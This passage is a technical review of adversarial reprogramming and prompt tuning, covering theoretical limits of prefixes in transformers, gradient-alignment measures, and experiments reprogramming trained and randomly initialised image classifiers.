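| All four | Sorting upwards, then adding 1 | 12 | 93 |
| All four | Counting equal digits | 12 | 1 |

The model in the first row had one layer with one head, which had learned to attend to the smallest digits first. A prefix can't reverse that order, but fine-tuning all the weights can, and it reached 85 per cent.

Without a prefix, the model in the second row scored about 25 per cent on each of its four tasks because its input didn't indicate which one the user wanted. The prefix supplied that information. Petrov and colleagues plotted the attention layer's outputs for ten inputs and found a separate cluster for each prefix. They think the layer prepares all four answers at once and that the shift caused by the prefix makes the MLP select one.

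In the counting task, the model must replace each digit with the number of times it occurs, so that 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1. A prefix failed at this even in a 40-layer model. The small number of learned parameters doesn't explain the failure. In a 4-layer model, Petrov and colleagues gave a 12-vector prefix the same number of parameters as LoRA, a method that learns small changes to the weights. LoRA reached 92 per cent accuracy and the prefix 0.

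The attention argument explains the sorting failure well but the counting failure less well. In a model with many layers, the ratios can change from the second layer on, so there might be a good prefix for counting that training didn't find. Petrov and colleagues first wrote that prompts and prefixes "cannot" learn tasks that need new attention patterns, but softened this to "may not be able to" in the version published in 2024. They also leave open how far results from such small models apply to large ones. A large language model has learned so many skills that a target task may rarely need an entirely new one.

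If prompts can only bring out existing skills, a prompt that makes a safety-trained model behave harmfully must rely on a skill that safety training did not remove. Petrov and colleagues draw this conclusion from the success of such prompts, but it is only as well supported as their claim about large models.

### Why some transformers can compute anything when prompted

Other proofs, including one by Petrov and colleagues in the same paper, show that a prompt can make a transformer compute any function of a very broad kind. If a transformer reads one token and answers with one token from a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^V possible rules from input to answer. An ordinary token placed before the input can select at most V of them, which is 3 out of 27 for a three-token vocabulary. A single learned vector can select any of the V^V rules, provided the transformer has suitable weights. The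 vector lists the answer for each possible input, and the transformer looks up the right entry without any change in how the input tokens attend to each other.

Later work extends this considerably. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) proves that one attention head with suitable weights can approximate any continuous function when given the right prefix. For functions that turn one sequence into another, the transformer needs depth proportional to the sequence's length. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2025) proves that there is a single finite transformer that can compute any computable function when given a suitable prompt. The construction in *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) needs only short prompts, but it requires a special activation function in the first layer.

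These results are compatible with the failures above because they show only that *some* transformer can do this. The first version of Petrov and colleagues' paper describes one that can't. In it, a frozen MLP multiplies everything by zero, so the information about the input is lost and no prefix can restore it. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such an MLP, but there is also no reason to expect it to produce the lookup machinery that the proofs rely on.

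Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, remove the need for specially chosen weights. They consider a transformer with a single attention layer, one head and random weights, and an input x that occupies one position. Their prompt makes the layer imitate a classical statistical method, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. This method takes known values y₁, …, y_n of a function at the points x₁, …, x_n and predicts its value at x by averaging them, with weights

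exp(−‖x − x_i‖² / 2h²)

Nearby points count most, and h sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. Attention also averages values with exponential weights. If we expand the squared distance, the only term that isn't linear in x is ‖x‖². This term is the same for every point, so it cancels when we scale the weights to add up to 1. Each prompt vector then needs only to produce the right linear score and carry the value y_i. Finding such a vector means solving a system of linear equations, much as in Englert and Lazić's construction, and a solution exists with probability 1 if the transformer's weights are random Gaussian. Adding a constant to the prompt's scores then makes the input's attention to itself negligible.

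This doesn't violate the limit on relative attention, because an input with only one position has no ratios to preserve. The prompt takes nearly all the attention, so a_i is close to 1, and the answer depends on how x divides its attention among the prompt vectors. Petrov and colleagues' prefixes made little use of this dependence on x.

It also needs a long prompt, with one vector for every known point. For functions with bounded slope on a domain of d dimensions, the guaranteed error with n prompt vectors falls roughly in proportion to n^(−2/(2 + d)). Halving it takes about 4 times as many vectors in two dimensions and 64 times as many in ten. Hsu and Lai calculate their prompt directly from the network's weights and the known values. A prefix learned by gradient descent can do much worse on a random network. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a prefix learned for a version of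 the language model GPT-2 with random weights barely beat always guessing the most common class.

### How much a prompt can hold

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that the number of separate items a transformer can memorise from a prompt grows at most linearly with the prompt's length. Hsu and Lai's construction, which uses one vector per point, fits this limit. The 2025 paper also proves an upper bound on new information that holds however long the prompt is. This seems to conflict with Hsu and Lai's guarantee, which keeps improving as the prompt grows, so the two results must rest on different assumptions. One difference may be that Hsu and Lai allow the entries of the prompt vectors to become larger and larger.

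High precision can make prompts impractically long. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* (2025) proves that prompts can make even a transformer with one layer and one head approximate any sufficiently smooth function from sequences to sequences. But the number of prompt vectors needed to memorise an arbitrary dataset grows at least exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes that fixed attention patterns are the main limit on prefixes in practice. In its experiments, prefixes changed the attention patterns of large language models considerably and still performed badly. Its formula for a layer's output is the same kind of mixture that Petrov and colleagues derived, so the two papers don't disagree about the algebra. The overall pattern can change substantially when attention moves from the text to the prefix, even if the ratios of attention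 between text tokens stay the same. In later layers, those ratios can change too.

*PrefixMemory-Tuning* instead points to how attention is divided between prefix and text. If all attention scores were equal, ten prefix vectors would receive 10 per cent of the attention in front of 90 tokens of text, but only 1 per cent in front of 990. A short prefix may therefore have little effect on a long text, while a long prefix dilutes what the model would have computed from a short text.

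In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) explain the limits of prompting by what the model learned in training. They argue that a network trained on many tasks behaves like a Bayesian predictor. It starts from the mix of tasks in its training data and gives more weight to those that fit the input so far. Suppose a model has learned to predict tosses of coins that land heads between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. A prompt of many heads will push its prediction towards 80 per cent, but no number of heads will push it to 95, because the model gives a coin that biased no prior probability. Getting it to predict 95 per cent would require changing the weights.

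This agrees with Petrov and colleagues' finding that prefixes select among skills the model has already learned. It probably describes prompts made of ordinary words better than soft prompts, because a learned vector need not resemble anything in the model's training data.

### One family of methods?

*Neural Network Reprogrammability*, a 2025 survey by Ye and colleagues, groups model reprogramming with prompt tuning and in-context learning. It classifies each method by whether the user's addition is fixed or learned, where it enters the model, what operation combines it with the input, and whether the output needs translating. The scheme covers both a frame of pixels and a worked example in a chatbot's prompt.

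Ye and colleagues attribute what these methods have in common to neural networks' sensitivity to their inputs, which also makes adversarial examples possible. But sensitivity doesn't determine which new tasks a network can be reprogrammed to do. A linear classifier can be very sensitive to small changes in its input, yet a fixed program can only shift each of its scores by a constant.

Methods that share this name also differ in how much of the task the user's addition does. A pixel frame is identical for every target input, while Neekhara and colleagues' table rewrites each text differently and may solve part of the task before the source model receives any input. A written instruction isn't fitted to training examples, so it can't overfit them as a learned prefix can.

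Ye and colleagues say that the number of parameters to learn depends on the target task's inputs and outputs and is largely independent of the model's size. This is true of a pixel program at a given image size, but not of a prefix, which needs its own vectors in every layer. The 12-vector prefix in Petrov and colleagues' 40-layer model consists of 480 learned vectors, and a wider model would make each vector longer.

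## The gradient account of one perturbation for all inputs

Proofs that a good program exists don't explain why gradient descent finds one for some networks and not for others. Zheng and colleagues (*Information Sciences*, 2023) looked for an explanation in the input gradients of the target examples. An example's input gradient is the gradient of its loss with respect to the input, and a small step against it reduces that loss most. A program makes the same change to every example, so it can reduce the average loss only if the changes that help different examples don't cancel out.

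### The best program under a linear approximation

Zheng and colleagues call the program δ and let each of its entries lie between −1 and 1. For n training inputs x_i with target labels y_i, the program should minimise the average loss

L(δ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(x_i + δ, h(y_i))

where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss and h(y_i) is the source label that stands for y_i. Let g_i be the input gradient of example i, with zeros at all positions that the mask protects. A small program changes the loss on that example by about δ · g_i. Averaging over the examples gives

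L(δ) ≈ L(0) + δ · g

where g is the average of the g_i. This is a first-order approximation, because it uses only the slope of the loss at the starting point and ignores how the slope changes along the way.

L(0) doesn't depend on the program, so the best program is the one that makes δ · g as negative as possible. This product is the sum of the terms δ_j g_j, one for each position, and the user can choose each δ_j separately. If g_j is positive, the best choice is −1, and if it is negative, the best choice is 1. The best program is therefore −sign(g), and it changes the loss by

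−(|g₁| + … + |g_d|) = −‖g‖₁

where ‖g‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values. For example, if g is (0.3, −0.2, 0.1), the best program is (−1, 1, −1) and the loss falls by 0.6.

A fainter program, with entries between −ε and ε, reduces the loss by ε‖g‖₁. If ε instead limits the program's Euclidean length, the best program points directly against g and reduces the loss by ε times the Euclidean length of g. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues had derived the same formulas in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) for ordinary adversarial examples, where the attacker changes a single image to increase its loss. Zheng and colleagues replaced the gradient for one image with the average gradient over many. They point out that their version also covers other universal perturbations, such as a single pattern that makes a network misclassify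 most photographs.

The approximation works well for the two-neuron network described earlier, which computes ReLU(x + p₁) + ReLU(−x + p₂). Suppose the classifier gives "yes" the probability 1/(1 + exp(1 − output)), and the target task is to answer "yes" to x = 1 and "no" to x = −1. Without a program, the output is 1 for both inputs, so each answer has a probability of 0.5 and the average loss is 0.69. The gradient is (−0.5, 0) for x = 1 and (0, 0.5) for x = −1, so g is (−0.25, 0.25) and the best program is (1, −1). With this program, the outputs are 2 and 0, so both answers are correct. The formula predicts a loss reduction of 0.5, but the actual reduction is 0.38 because the loss falls more slowly as the answers improve.

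### What r measures

Zheng and colleagues summarise the agreement between gradients in one number, the gradient alignment

r = ‖g‖₁ / ((1/n) Σ ‖g_i‖₁)

which lies between 0 and 1. If every input could have its own program, the loss on input i would fall by about ‖g_i‖₁, so the denominator is the average reduction from individually tailored programs. The numerator is the reduction from one shared program. In other words, r is the share of the possible first-order gain that remains when all inputs must use the same program.

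The gain shrinks only where gradients have opposite signs at the same position. In the two-neuron example, r is 1 because the first position matters only for x = 1 and the second only for x = −1. If the gradients were (1, 0) and (−1, 0) instead, r would be 0, because any change that helped one input would hurt the other equally.

As Zheng and colleagues note, r can therefore be 1 even if the gradients point in very different directions. They also write that it is enough for the gradients to be orthogonal (to have a dot product of zero), which is true of their example, (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0), but not in general. The gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) are also orthogonal, but their average is (1, 0) and r is only 0.5. "Alignment" is thus a slightly misleading name for r, which measures how little the gradients cancel.

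This matters for their expectation that r tends to be high when inputs have many dimensions, because independent random vectors are then nearly orthogonal. Independent random gradients have opposite signs at about half of all positions, so they largely cancel out. If their entries are Gaussian with mean 0, r is about 1/√n for n examples, however many pixels there are. This is about 14 per cent for 50 examples and 1.4 per cent for 5,000, so values of r are comparable only if they come from the same number of examples.

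The largest possible reduction in loss is r multiplied by the average size of the individual gradients, so a network that hardly responds to its input can have a high r and still gain almost nothing from a program. Zheng and colleagues base their theory on ‖g‖₁ but report r in their experiments.

They also say that ‖g‖₁ grows in proportion to the number of input dimensions, which would be true if the gradient's typical entry stayed the same size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that it shrinks in networks with larger inputs, because designers scale a neuron's initial weights according to its number of inputs. With d inputs, a typical weight has a size of about 1/√d, so the sum of the d weights' absolute values grows like √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this growth rate for the gradients of many kinds of untrained networks. In their experiments it persisted after training, although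 strong regularisation weakened it. Enlarging only the frame on a given network leaves the weights unchanged. Each new pixel then adds the absolute value of its gradient entry to ‖g‖₁, and the total grows linearly only if the new entries are typically as large as the old ones.

### From one step to ten thousand

In practice, Zheng and colleagues compute the program in many small steps instead of using the one-step solution −sign(g). Their algorithm starts with a program of zeros and goes through the training images in batches of 50. For each batch, it computes the average gradient, changes every pixel of the frame by 0.005 in the direction that lowers the loss, and clips the pixel values to the range from −1 to 1. After each pass through the 5,000 images, it computes the loss on all of them and saves the program if this loss is the lowest so far. After 100 passes, or 10,000 steps, it returns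 the saved program.

A pixel needs at least 200 steps to get from 0 to 1, which is two full passes, and the gradients change in the meantime. The first-order formula therefore describes each small step well but the whole search poorly. Applied to the whole range of pixel values, it can give impossible results. For example, a classifier that gives ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.3. If ‖g‖₁ were 10, the formula would predict a loss of −7.7 with the best program, but cross-entropy can't be negative. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues warn that higher-order terms may outweigh the first-order one for changes of finite size. The first-order term dominated in their experiments, but they studied changes too small for people to notice, whereas a reprogramming frame may use the full range of colours.

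A lower loss also doesn't guarantee better accuracy. *Model Reprogramming Demystified* reports experiments that placed a learned frame around CIFAR-10 images and used image classifiers of varying depth as source models. When a deeper VGG network replaced a shallower one, the loss on the target task fell from 18.4 to 5.9, but accuracy also fell, from 14 to 10 per cent, which is no better than guessing. The loss fell because the deeper network was less confident in its wrong predictions.

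### The fourteen tasks

Zheng and colleagues tested their account on the image classifiers AlexNet (2012) and EfficientNet (2019), and on CWNet, a much smaller network with four convolutional layers and two fully connected layers of 200 neurons. The source tasks were ImageNet, MNIST and the ten characters for digits in HCL2000, a collection of handwritten Chinese characters. The target tasks were MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the same HCL2000 digits. Four of the fourteen reprogramming tasks used AlexNet or EfficientNet with random weights.

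All networks took inputs of 224 by 224 pixels in three colour channels. The label mapping paired the ten source classes with the ten target classes in their listed order. For ImageNet networks, Zheng and colleagues kept only the first ten outputs, so the network could not predict any of the other 990 classes.

They computed r before and after optimising the program. These are the results for AlexNet, in per cent:

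| Source task | Target task | Accuracy | r before | r after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Chinese digits | 97.2 | 19.3 | 19.4 |
| ImageNet | MNIST | 90.1 | 29.0 | 18.8 |
| MNIST | Chinese digits | 49.1 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 46.0 | 13.6 | 11.3 |
| None (random weights) | Chinese digits | 28.7 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Chinese digits | MNIST | 21.8 | 92.1 | 5.3 |
| None (random weights) | MNIST | 20.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

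EfficientNet pretrained on ImageNet did slightly better than AlexNet, with 98.1 per cent accuracy on Chinese digits and 90.6 per cent on MNIST. With random weights, it did no better than guessing, at 9.0 and 11.8 per cent. CWNet reached 45.3 per cent on Chinese digits after training on MNIST, but only 19.1 per cent on MNIST after training on Chinese digits.

Reprogramming therefore worked on four tasks, all involving an ImageNet network and digits. It failed on six, namely the four with random weights and the two that reprogrammed a network trained on Chinese digits to classify MNIST. Accuracy on the remaining four was around half.

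Across the fourteen tasks, accuracy correlated strongly with r after optimisation (Pearson correlation 0.98, p < 10⁻⁸). Accuracy did not correlate significantly with r before optimisation, mainly because of the two networks trained on Chinese digits.

The correlation of 0.98 is less impressive because the points form three clusters. The tasks that worked differ from the failures in their source models as well as in r. Their models were trained on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, while the failures used models that were trained on a ten-class dataset or not trained at all. Almost anything that is higher in ImageNet networks would therefore correlate with accuracy in this sample. Zheng and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't determine whether the number of classes matters.

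Within a cluster, r is a less reliable predictor of accuracy. On Chinese digits, CWNet had a higher r after optimisation than AlexNet (13.6 per cent compared to 9.1) but slightly lower accuracy.

Zheng and colleagues also conclude from the fourteen tasks that reprogramming works best when the target task is simple and the source model has learned a complex function. A small network cannot learn such a function, and a large one may not if its own training task was small and easy. This fits AlexNet's failure after training on Chinese digits, since that dataset has only 7,000 training images. But r doesn't measure how complex the learned function is, so the correlation between r and accuracy doesn't support this explanation in particular.

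### Larger programs

The first-order formula also implies that a larger frame should help, since it adds positions to ‖g‖₁. Zheng and colleagues tested this on the four successful tasks with programs of 64, 128 and 224 pixels in width and height. These are the accuracies in per cent, with r after optimisation in brackets:

| Network | Target task | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
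| EfficientNet | Chinese digits | 89.9 (17.8) | 96.0 (14.5) | 98.1 (21.1) |
| AlexNet | Chinese digits | 88.4 (16.4) | 97.1 (16.8) | 97.2 (19.4) |
| EfficientNet | MNIST | 70.6 (8.2) | 84.0 (17.2) | 90.6 (20.3) |
| AlexNet | MNIST | 76.5 (7.2) | 84.6 (11.4) | 90.1 (18.8) |

Accuracy always rose with program size, but not in proportion to it. Enlarging the program around an MNIST digit by a factor of 15, from the smallest size of 3,312 pixels to the largest of 49,392, raised AlexNet's accuracy by 13.6 points. Zheng and colleagues conclude that size matters much less than alignment.

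The improvement isn't strong evidence for the gradient account, because other explanations also predict it. A larger frame can reproduce any smaller one by leaving its outer pixels at zero, so with a perfect search its training loss would never be higher, whatever the gradients look like.

These results also make it hard to find a value of r that separates success from failure. With the smallest program, AlexNet had an r of 7.2 per cent and classified 76.5 per cent of the MNIST digits correctly. CWNet had almost twice that r on Chinese digits but classified fewer than half of them correctly. For EfficientNet on Chinese digits, going from 64 to 128 pixels raised accuracy by 6 points while r fell.

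### Why the Chinese-digit networks had such a high r

Zheng and colleagues expected CWNet to be easy to reprogram from Chinese digits to Arabic ones, since both tasks involve digits. Even after they tuned the settings, it classified only 19.1 per cent of the MNIST digits correctly. Yet its r before optimisation was 92.8 per cent, the highest in the study, and AlexNet's was 92.1 per cent after training on the same Chinese digits. Optimisation reduced both values to about 5 per cent.

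Zheng and colleagues treat these two networks as outliers. They consider the gradients at this stage not very informative because the networks still group most of the padded target images together. The softmax gradient formula suggests a more specific reason, which is that r is high when a classifier confidently puts every input in the same class, whether or not reprogramming is possible.

The two-neuron network without its ReLUs is the simplest case. Its output is the same for both inputs under every program, so nobody can reprogram it. If it gives "yes" a probability of 50 per cent for both inputs, their gradients are exact opposites and r is 0. If that probability starts at 99 per cent instead, r is 0.98, because the input that should get a "no" has a large gradient and the other has almost none to cancel it.

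With more classes, the loss on input i is the logarithm of exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K), minus z_t, where t is the source class that stands for the correct label. Its gradient is

g_i = p₁∇z₁ + … + p_K∇z_K − ∇z_t

where p_k is the probability of class k and ∇z_k is the gradient of its logit with respect to the input. In a linear classifier, ∇z_k is simply the list of weights w_k, which is the same for every input. Suppose such a classifier gives nearly all the probability to class c for every input. Then g_i is approximately w_c − w_t. The gradient of every misclassified input contains w_c, because lowering the logit of class c would help all of them.

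Now take ten equally common classes, and suppose that the weights of each class are nonzero only on that class's own set of pixels, with absolute values that add up to a. For the nine classes other than c, ‖g_i‖₁ is 2a. Inputs that belong to class c have a gradient close to zero, so the average of the ‖g_i‖₁ is 1.8a. The average gradient is

g = 0.9 w_c − 0.1 (sum of the other nine w_t)

Its L1 norm is 0.9a + 9 × 0.1a = 1.8a as well, so r = 1.

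A program can only shift each of this classifier's logits by a constant. The program −sign(g) lowers the logit of class c by a and raises the other nine by a for every input. This may reduce the loss considerably, because class c no longer gets all the probability, but it doesn't help the classifier distinguish a 3 from an 8.

The separate sets of pixels simplify the arithmetic, but the result doesn't depend on them. If all the weights are independent and Gaussian and every class uses every pixel, r is still about 0.75, far above the 0.1 to 0.2 typical of the ImageNet networks after optimisation.

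For any linear classifier, the average gradient is

g = Σ_k (p̄_k − q_k) w_k

where p̄_k is the average probability that the classifier gives class k, and q_k is the share of the inputs that belong to this class. Once the two match for every class, g is zero, no matter how many inputs the classifier gets wrong. A program that corrects these totals therefore uses up the entire first-order gain.

This matches the change in the two networks trained on Chinese digits, whose r fell from over 92 to about 5 per cent while accuracy stayed low. The explanation requires the early, lumped predictions to be confident as well, which the published results don't show. The same explanation would also account for the low r of the random-weight networks, which was between 4 and 7 per cent before optimisation. If their logits are nearly equal, each class gets about a tenth of the probability, which matches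 its share of the inputs.

In a nonlinear network, ∇z_k varies between inputs, so g has a second part. This part comes from the covariance between the errors and the logit gradients across inputs, and it can remain after the class totals match. The two-neuron network with its ReLUs has only this part, since its totals match from the start, and that is why the program (1, −1) can make it distinguish the two inputs. A high r alone isn't enough to tell which part it comes from.

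### Whether r can forecast success

Englert and Lazić object that r before optimisation did not correlate significantly with accuracy, and that it is unclear how anyone could use r after optimisation to predict success. By then the user already has a program and can measure its accuracy directly. They also call the correlation after optimisation unsurprising, and a simple calculation supports them.

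An input that the network classifies correctly and confidently has a gradient close to zero, so when accuracy is high, only a few inputs contribute much to g. Suppose only the misclassified inputs have sizeable gradients, and these are independent Gaussian vectors of similar size. For m such inputs, r is about 1/√m. Among 1,000 inputs, 800 mistakes would then give an r of 3.5 per cent, and 20 mistakes would give 22 per cent. The measured values ranged from 3.4 to 21.1 per cent. Real gradients aren't independent, so this doesn't prove that the correlation arose this way. But in this calculation r rises with accuracy even though the gradients share no common direction, so successful optimisation may be what produces a high r.

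After optimisation, r can also be zero even if the program works perfectly, because g is zero at a minimum of the average loss where no pixel has reached its limit. In practice r stays above zero, either because some pixels are held at −1 or 1 when moving past that limit would lower the loss, or because the search hasn't converged. Its value therefore depends partly on the limits and the step size.

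Still, r has narrower uses. If the program has to be very faint, the first-order formula is accurate, and r measures how much of the gain is lost by using the same program for all inputs. It can also help explain why a search has stalled. If r is close to zero while the individual gradients are still large, the inputs need conflicting changes at that point, and further small steps will do little, though a better program may exist elsewhere.

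The formula for linear classifiers also suggests a way to make r a better early warning. Before measuring r, the user could add a separate constant to each logit so that the average probabilities match the class shares. For a linear classifier with weights that differ between classes, r would then be 0 instead of a misleading 1. Whether this corrected r would predict accuracy in deep networks is an open question.

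Later work mostly uses other quantities. Chen's overview repeats the result about ‖g‖₁ as one explanation of when reprogramming succeeds. *Model Reprogramming Demystified* relies on the smallest eigenvalue of its similarity matrix, whose entries compare how the outputs for two inputs respond to changes in the learned numbers. If these numbers are the entries of a program, the matrix for the two-neuron network is

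(1, 0; 0, 1)

with one row for each input, and its smallest eigenvalue is 1. Without the ReLUs, both inputs respond identically, every entry is 2, and the smallest eigenvalue is 0. This stays the same however confident the classifier is at the start, so the eigenvalue doesn't have the weakness that makes r misleading for a linear classifier.

However, the eigenvalue only gives an upper bound on the training loss, so a value of zero removes the guarantee but doesn't prove that reprogramming must fail. The theory also assumes very wide networks. In the experiments of *Model Reprogramming Demystified*, the smallest eigenvalue was larger for deeper source models, so the loss should have fallen with depth on both the source and the target task. The paper reports that it did for VGG and ResNet, but not consistently for a plain convolutional network. It attributes the exception to a violated assumption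 about how the source and target data relate.

Ye and colleagues do not use gradients in their main analysis, which covers source models that return only a label. They ask which groups of target inputs receive the same source label under the best available program. Calculating r requires both gradients and a fixed label mapping. A different mapping changes the gradients and may change r, even though the network stays the same.

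## Trained and untrained networks as targets

Reprogramming doesn't change the source model's weights, so replacing them with random numbers is one way to test what they contribute. Early experiments suggested that a network must learn some task before anyone can reprogram it. Later experiments got good results from untrained networks whose internal signals had a sensible scale. A theorem from 2022 shows that training can even make reprogramming fail.

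### The 2018 experiments with random weights

Elsayed and colleagues repeated their MNIST experiment on the same six architectures with random weights. Five classified between 10.3 and 45.4 per cent of the test digits correctly, while the trained versions of all six had reached about 95 per cent or more. The sixth, ResNet V2 50, scored 93.3 per cent without training and 95.0 per cent with it.

Elsayed and colleagues concluded that a network's original task is important for reprogramming. The result surprised them because theoretical work had shown that very wide random networks can perform tasks without any training of their intermediate weights, and other researchers had used random networks to generate images. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that the random weights might be badly scaled. They couldn't tell whether no good program existed for the random networks or the search had failed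 to find one.

The comparison is less clean because the searches differed in length. For the trained networks, the optimiser processed 24 million digits in total. It processed only 4.8 million for the random versions of ResNet V2 101 and 152, which scored 17.6 and 10.3 per cent, and 12 million for the random ResNet V2 50. But shorter searches can't fully explain the random networks' low scores, because the optimiser processed 20 million digits for the random Inception V4, which still scored only 18.6 per cent.

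### Batch normalisation in an untrained network

Englert and Lazić traced the problem to *batch normalisation*, a type of layer that keeps signals at a steady scale as they pass through a network. During training, the layer subtracts the mean of each filter's outputs over a batch of images and divides by their standard deviation. It also keeps running averages of the mean and variance. After training, it uses these stored averages instead, so the result for one image no longer depends on the others in the batch.

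Suppose a filter's values have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 5. Batch normalisation turns a value of 45 into 1 and a value of 35 into −1. A ReLU then passes the 1 and blocks the −1. Without normalisation, the ReLU would pass both original values, as it would for nearly every image. A ReLU that is always on acts linearly, so it is no use to a program.

In an untrained network, the stored mean is 0 and the stored variance is 1 by default. Subtracting 0 and dividing by 1 changes nothing, so the network behaves as if it had no normalisation layers. This does more damage in deeper networks. Each block in a ResNet adds its output to its own input. If the output is as strong as the input and unrelated to it, the variance of the signal doubles. The signal's standard deviation would then grow by a factor of 256 over the 16 blocks of ResNet V2 50, about 93,000 over the 33 blocks of ResNet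 V2 101 and 34 million over the 50 blocks of ResNet V2 152. This would fit the order of their accuracies in 2018, but neither Elsayed and colleagues nor Englert and Lazić measured the signals.

As a remedy, Englert and Lazić generated 50 images of pure noise, with every pixel drawn independently, and passed them through the random network once, as a single batch. Each normalisation layer recorded the mean and variance of its input and used them to normalise its output. Englert and Lazić left the weights random and then froze the whole network, including the stored statistics. Since the images were noise, the statistics contained no information about photographs or digits.

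### Random networks with working normalisation

Englert and Lazić tested six architectures, four of which Elsayed and colleagues had also used. They combined the digits with the program in two ways. The first was the familiar frame, with the digit in the middle, and they varied the digit's share of the picture's width. In the second, they enlarged the digit image I to the full size of the program P and blended the two:

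v · I + (1 − v) · P

With v = 0.046, the digit image makes up 4.6 per cent of the blend and is only faintly visible.

They trained each program for 20 passes through the 60,000 training digits, and repeated every experiment five times with new random weights. The table compares their average MNIST accuracies with the 2018 results, in per cent. The frame results are for digit images about a tenth as wide as the picture, which is close to the 2018 proportions. The blend results are for v = 0.046.

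| Network | Trained, frame (2018) | Random, frame (2018) | Random, frame (2022) | Random, blend (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.5 | 45.4 | 77.3 | 90.2 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 95.0 | 93.3 | 77.1 | 88.8 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 96.6 | 17.6 | 78.3 | 90.9 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 95.3 | 10.3 | 33.6 | 72.0 |
| Inception V4 | 96.5 | 18.6 | – | – |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 97.4 | 11.4 | – | – |
| ResNet-50 | – | – | 67.2 | 91.1 |
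| EfficientNet-B0 | – | – | 88.5 | 91.8 |

These results show that reprogramming can work on an untrained network. Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it "usually fails" on such networks, and *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022), a study of defences, repeats the statement. It accurately describes the experiments up to 2021, but failure isn't a general property of random weights.

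The results are weaker evidence that batch normalisation was the cause, because Englert and Lazić report no runs with the default statistics and so don't isolate the effect of resetting them. Their searches differed from the 2018 searches in other ways, including the optimiser's settings. ResNet V2 50 did worse with a frame in 2022 than in 2018, perhaps because its search was a tenth as long.

How the image and program were combined also made a large difference. Five of the six networks did considerably worse when the digit image made up 46 per cent of the blend instead of 4.6 per cent. ResNet V2 101, for example, fell from 90.9 to 42.9 per cent. The sixth network, EfficientNet-B0, improved to 95.1 per cent. When the digit image made up only 0.1 per cent, every network was close to guessing. Englert and Lazić compare this intermediate optimum to the radius ρ in their theory, since the blend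 proportion and ρ both set the strength of the target input relative to the program.

Another reason may be that Englert and Lazić used random noise to calibrate the normalisation layers' stored means and variances. Every program also starts as such noise, and in a blend with v = 0.046 the program supplies more than 95 per cent of the picture, so the layers receive almost exactly the kind of input they were calibrated for. A stronger digit image makes the input less like the noise, so the stored means and variances fit it less well.

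Some averages include searches that failed completely. When the digit image took up 46 per cent of the picture's width, EfficientNet-B0 averaged 51.5 per cent with a standard deviation of 45.1 points. Englert and Lazić explain that in cases like this, some of the five searches found a good program and others found nothing useful. A failed search can score well below 10 per cent, because the network may choose any of its 1,000 classes and only ten of them stand for digits. It is not known whether these failures come from the particular random weights or from the program's starting value.

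### Where training still helps

Even with reset statistics, the random networks mostly scored 5 to 10 points below the trained ones on MNIST, which is an easy task. With the same blend, the six random networks scored between 69.8 and 77.2 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and between 42.9 and 75.6 per cent on handwritten Japanese characters. Englert and Lazić didn't run trained networks on these two tasks, so the gap there is unknown. They suggest trying random networks on harder tasks than these three.

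Batch normalisation can't explain every earlier failure. Its absence plausibly explains why Zheng and colleagues' random EfficientNet did no better than guessing on MNIST. But their random AlexNet also failed, and AlexNet dates from 2012, three years before batch normalisation was invented. Its signals may still have been badly scaled. Zheng and colleagues also trained their program on only 5,000 images.

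Neekhara and colleagues compared trained and random networks on a wider range of tasks in *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming* (2021), where they used image classifiers to classify text and DNA sequences. Trained convolutional networks did significantly better than random ones on every task. They also tested a *vision transformer*, which cuts an image into patches and processes them as a language model processes tokens. Its trained and random versions were about equally good at identifying the sentiment or topic of a text, and the random version had the highest accuracy on IMDB film reviews, but the trained version was much better on the two DNA tasks.

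Neekhara and colleagues attribute this difference to the tasks. Word counts reveal much about a text's sentiment or topic, whereas their DNA tasks depend on the structure of the sequence. The learned input transformation can give each word a distinctive patch, so the network mainly has to combine the patches, and random weights may be good enough for that. The transformer's success also fits the scaling explanation. Vision transformers use *layer normalisation*, which computes the mean and variance from each input and needs no stored statistics, so it works in an untrained network.

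Englert and Lazić point out that sensitivity to subtle patterns learned in training can't fully explain why reprogramming works, because random networks can be reprogrammed too and haven't learned any such patterns. This explanation draws on Ilyas and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that adversarial examples exist because networks learn patterns that are useful for prediction but that people don't notice.

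### How training can leave a network with two directions

Englert and Lazić also proved a result in the opposite direction, for networks that have learned to separate two classes. These are the same kind of two-layer ReLU network as in their construction with helpful and unhelpful neurons.

The training data must be *orthogonally separable*, meaning that any two inputs from the same class have a positive dot product and any two from different classes have a dot product of zero or less. For example, suppose the positive inputs are (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the negative inputs are (−1, −1) and (−2, 0). The dot product is 4 for the two positive inputs, 2 for the two negative inputs, and −2 or lower for every pair from different classes.

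Training uses gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) on the logistic or exponential loss. The proof makes two assumptions about the initial weights. The absolute value of each neuron's second-layer weight must equal the length of its first-layer weight vector. At least one input from each class must also activate a neuron whose output favours the correct answer. Earlier proofs also required very small initial weights, but Englert and Lazić's does not.

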